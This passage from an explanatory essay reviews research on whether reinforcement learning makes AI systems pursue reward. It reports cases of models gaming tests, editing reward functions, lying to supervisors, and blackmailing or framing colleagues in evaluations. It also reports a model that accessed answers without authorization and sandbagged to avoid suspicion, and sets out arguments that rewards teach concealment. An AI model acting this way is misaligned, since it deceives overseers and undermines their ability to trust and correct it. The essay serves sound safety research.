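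Turner's argument was mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly. Others pointed out that some programs also plan. AlphaZero searches for moves that lead to a predicted win, so it comes much closer to pursuing its reward. This is a good objection to claims about reinforcement learning in general. But the search relies on a learned prediction of reward, and the critic in CoinRun, the part of the agent that makes such predictions, shows that they can be based on the wrong thing.

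Language models raise a more serious difficulty. Turner had reasoned that a system can't be rewarded for thinking about reward before it has the concept, and that by the time it has the concept it will already have other goals. But a pretrained model has read a great deal about reward before its reward training begins. Turner later conceded this and said he considered reward-seeking systems more likely than he had in 2022. He still predicted that standard training would not produce a system that cares mainly about the reward signal.

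He also distinguished two things that people call reward hacking. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended solution, whereas a model that rewrites its own reward function is pursuing the reward number itself. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic gave a model a gradual series of opportunities to cheat, ending with the chance to edit its reward function. It edited the function in far less than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This low rate supports Turner's prediction about tampering, but it is weaker evidence about what the model was pursuing, because a system can seek a high score without changing the function that assigns it.

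### Models that reason about their grader

Some models write about how they are being scored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied this reasoning in OpenAI's o3 and in newer models. According to OpenAI, this reasoning increased during reward training aimed at improving the models' abilities, and it appeared in games as well as in tests. But "to get a high reward" may only mean "to do this well", or may be a phrase repeated from the training text. To find out whether the grader matters to a model, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

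Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this with invented documents in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They started with checkpoints of o3 (versions saved partway through training) from a run without safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on thousands of articles and memos which said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

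| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

What the documents said about the grader had only a small effect on the early checkpoint's behaviour but a large effect on the late checkpoint's. To check that the method could detect a known preference, Højmark and colleagues also tested models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

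The same tendency appeared in tasks that did not involve honesty. When the documents said that the grader and another party preferred different code styles, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints used the grader's preferred style more, on average across 14 coding evaluations. This trend was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. When the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the checkpoints' choices changed little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

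These results are evidence against a broad reading of Turner's argument, in which reward shapes a system but plays no part in its decisions. After the late checkpoint learned that the grader rewards honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, which is close to choosing reward over completing the task. But the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, and none of these models tried to alter the reward signal. The experiment doesn't show whether the models sought the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

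### When cheating spreads

Rewarding a model for cheating on one kind of task can change how it behaves on others. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks whose tests could be fooled. After learning to fool the tests, which is called reward hacking, the models also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. The misalignment was much weaker when the training prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable, although the models still hacked and earned reward for it.

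In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems with tests altered to be wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and the prompt hinted at both methods. In some runs, the prompt also included a sentence describing reward hacking as aligned behaviour in this setting.

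The researchers then scored each model's misconduct from 0 to 1, averaging ten measures. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules to expand its own role. The models that learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those that had permission scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

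Both groups earned reward for passing the same faulty tests, so the rewards alone don't easily explain why permission made a difference. One explanation is that pretraining links cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, so rewarding cheating strengthens those too. If the prompt permits the hack, the model is following instructions, and rewarding it does less to strengthen other bad conduct. If this is right, how a model generalizes from a reward depends on how its earlier training and the prompt lead it to interpret the rewarded action.

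Another possible explanation, which requires no such reading of the situation, is that if a prompt already makes a model likely to cheat, training needs to change the model less to make it cheat. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate flawed answers, using prompts that explicitly asked for the flaw. Afterwards, the models showed less of the flaw than models trained without such prompts. Prompts that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training also protected better against learning it, which supports this explanation. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't yet show how much each contributes.

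Permission in the prompt worked better than a general belief that hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, and approved of its own hacks. Yet after it learned to hack in training, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than the models that had received neither documents nor permission. In a separate test, documents that linked hacking with judging actions by their consequences made the model judge that way after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. They used one model and one set of tasks, so this is more of a hypothesis than an established rule.

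Other models gave less consistent results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models, all of which learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks. When the models learned about the hacks from documents instead, one model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but a second run of the same model did so in 39%, and both runs gave few misaligned answers to general questions. Permission to hack had no clear benefit in the one model where it was tested. Golechha and colleagues suggest that weaker models may not associate hacking with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does. That would explain both their results and Anthropic's, but confirming it would require measuring the association before training and showing that it predicts how far misalignment spreads.

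Permission may also confine misbehaviour to certain contexts instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models that researchers trained on insecure code with a prompt calling the model malicious and evil. Earlier work had found that this prompt reduced misbehaviour in ordinary tests. But the models still misbehaved under some other prompts, including a harmless one, so tests that didn't use those prompts would have missed the problem.

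Reasoning about graders doesn't always come with other misconduct. In a passage quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that they found no misaligned behaviour when they ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study. Successful reward hacking was also rare in their training runs, so there may have been too little of it to lead to other misconduct. Another possible explanation, raised in the online discussion of *Metagaming matters*, is that a model sometimes treats a bad action as permitted because it has found an interpretation in which its developers wanted it.

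### Rewards for outward behaviour

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that rewards tend to teach concealment when they depend only on outward behaviour and not on what the system is thinking. He calls these "behaviorist" rewards. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a lie earns 1 if nobody notices and loses 10 if somebody does. An agent that never lies earns 0, and one that lies only when nobody can check earns 1 each time. The rewards favour the second agent because the penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught.

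In 2025 Byrnes applied this argument to Silver and Sutton's proposal for agents that learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Silver and Sutton had suggested that developers could correct a bad reward gradually, for example by changing it when people showed concern. Byrnes objected that an agent can also avoid such corrections by keeping people from noticing anything worrying. He thought it made little difference whether the agent was thinking about reward or had come to treat deception as normal.

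Some recent model behaviour resembles what Byrnes describes. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Golechha and colleagues found that some models wrote reasoning that seemed to tackle a problem honestly, then hacked the test. This happened more when training penalized the models for drifting from their starting point. Their rewards didn't depend on whether the reasoning was honest, so the honest-looking reasoning may have been a habit from earlier training rather than concealment.

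Byrnes agreed that developers will notice flagrant cheating and train it away, since customers don't want software that lies to them, and he expected AI companies to fix o3's dishonesty soon. The problem has lasted longer than he expected. According to Højmark and colleagues, when the evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. Byrnes is concerned that even a successful fix would cover only the cheating that developers can detect.

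Turner's argument suggests a better reply. Rewards do not fully determine goals, so a system penalized for lying might become averse to lying itself, as many people do. It cannot be rewarded for an undetectable lie it never tries. Brown and Young's results make this more plausible, since goals learned early can persist and hold back later ones. The reply is less reassuring for the agents that Byrnes and Silver and Sutton have in mind, which would keep learning for years. They would have many more chances to discover a lie that earns reward, and each success would strengthen the habit.

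Byrnes thinks human social instincts may show how to design better rewards. In an online discussion, the researcher Wei Dai raised the case of a captured revolutionary who dies under torture rather than reveal a secret, which seems to show that people don't always pursue reward. Byrnes answered that wanting others' admiration is also a source of reward and can outweigh pain. Since one can propose a reward to fit any behaviour, this answer explains the prisoner's choice only if there is independent evidence of such a drive. Byrnes hopes to find that evidence in the brain circuits that produce social feelings, and he presents this as a research programme, not a finished plan for safe AI.
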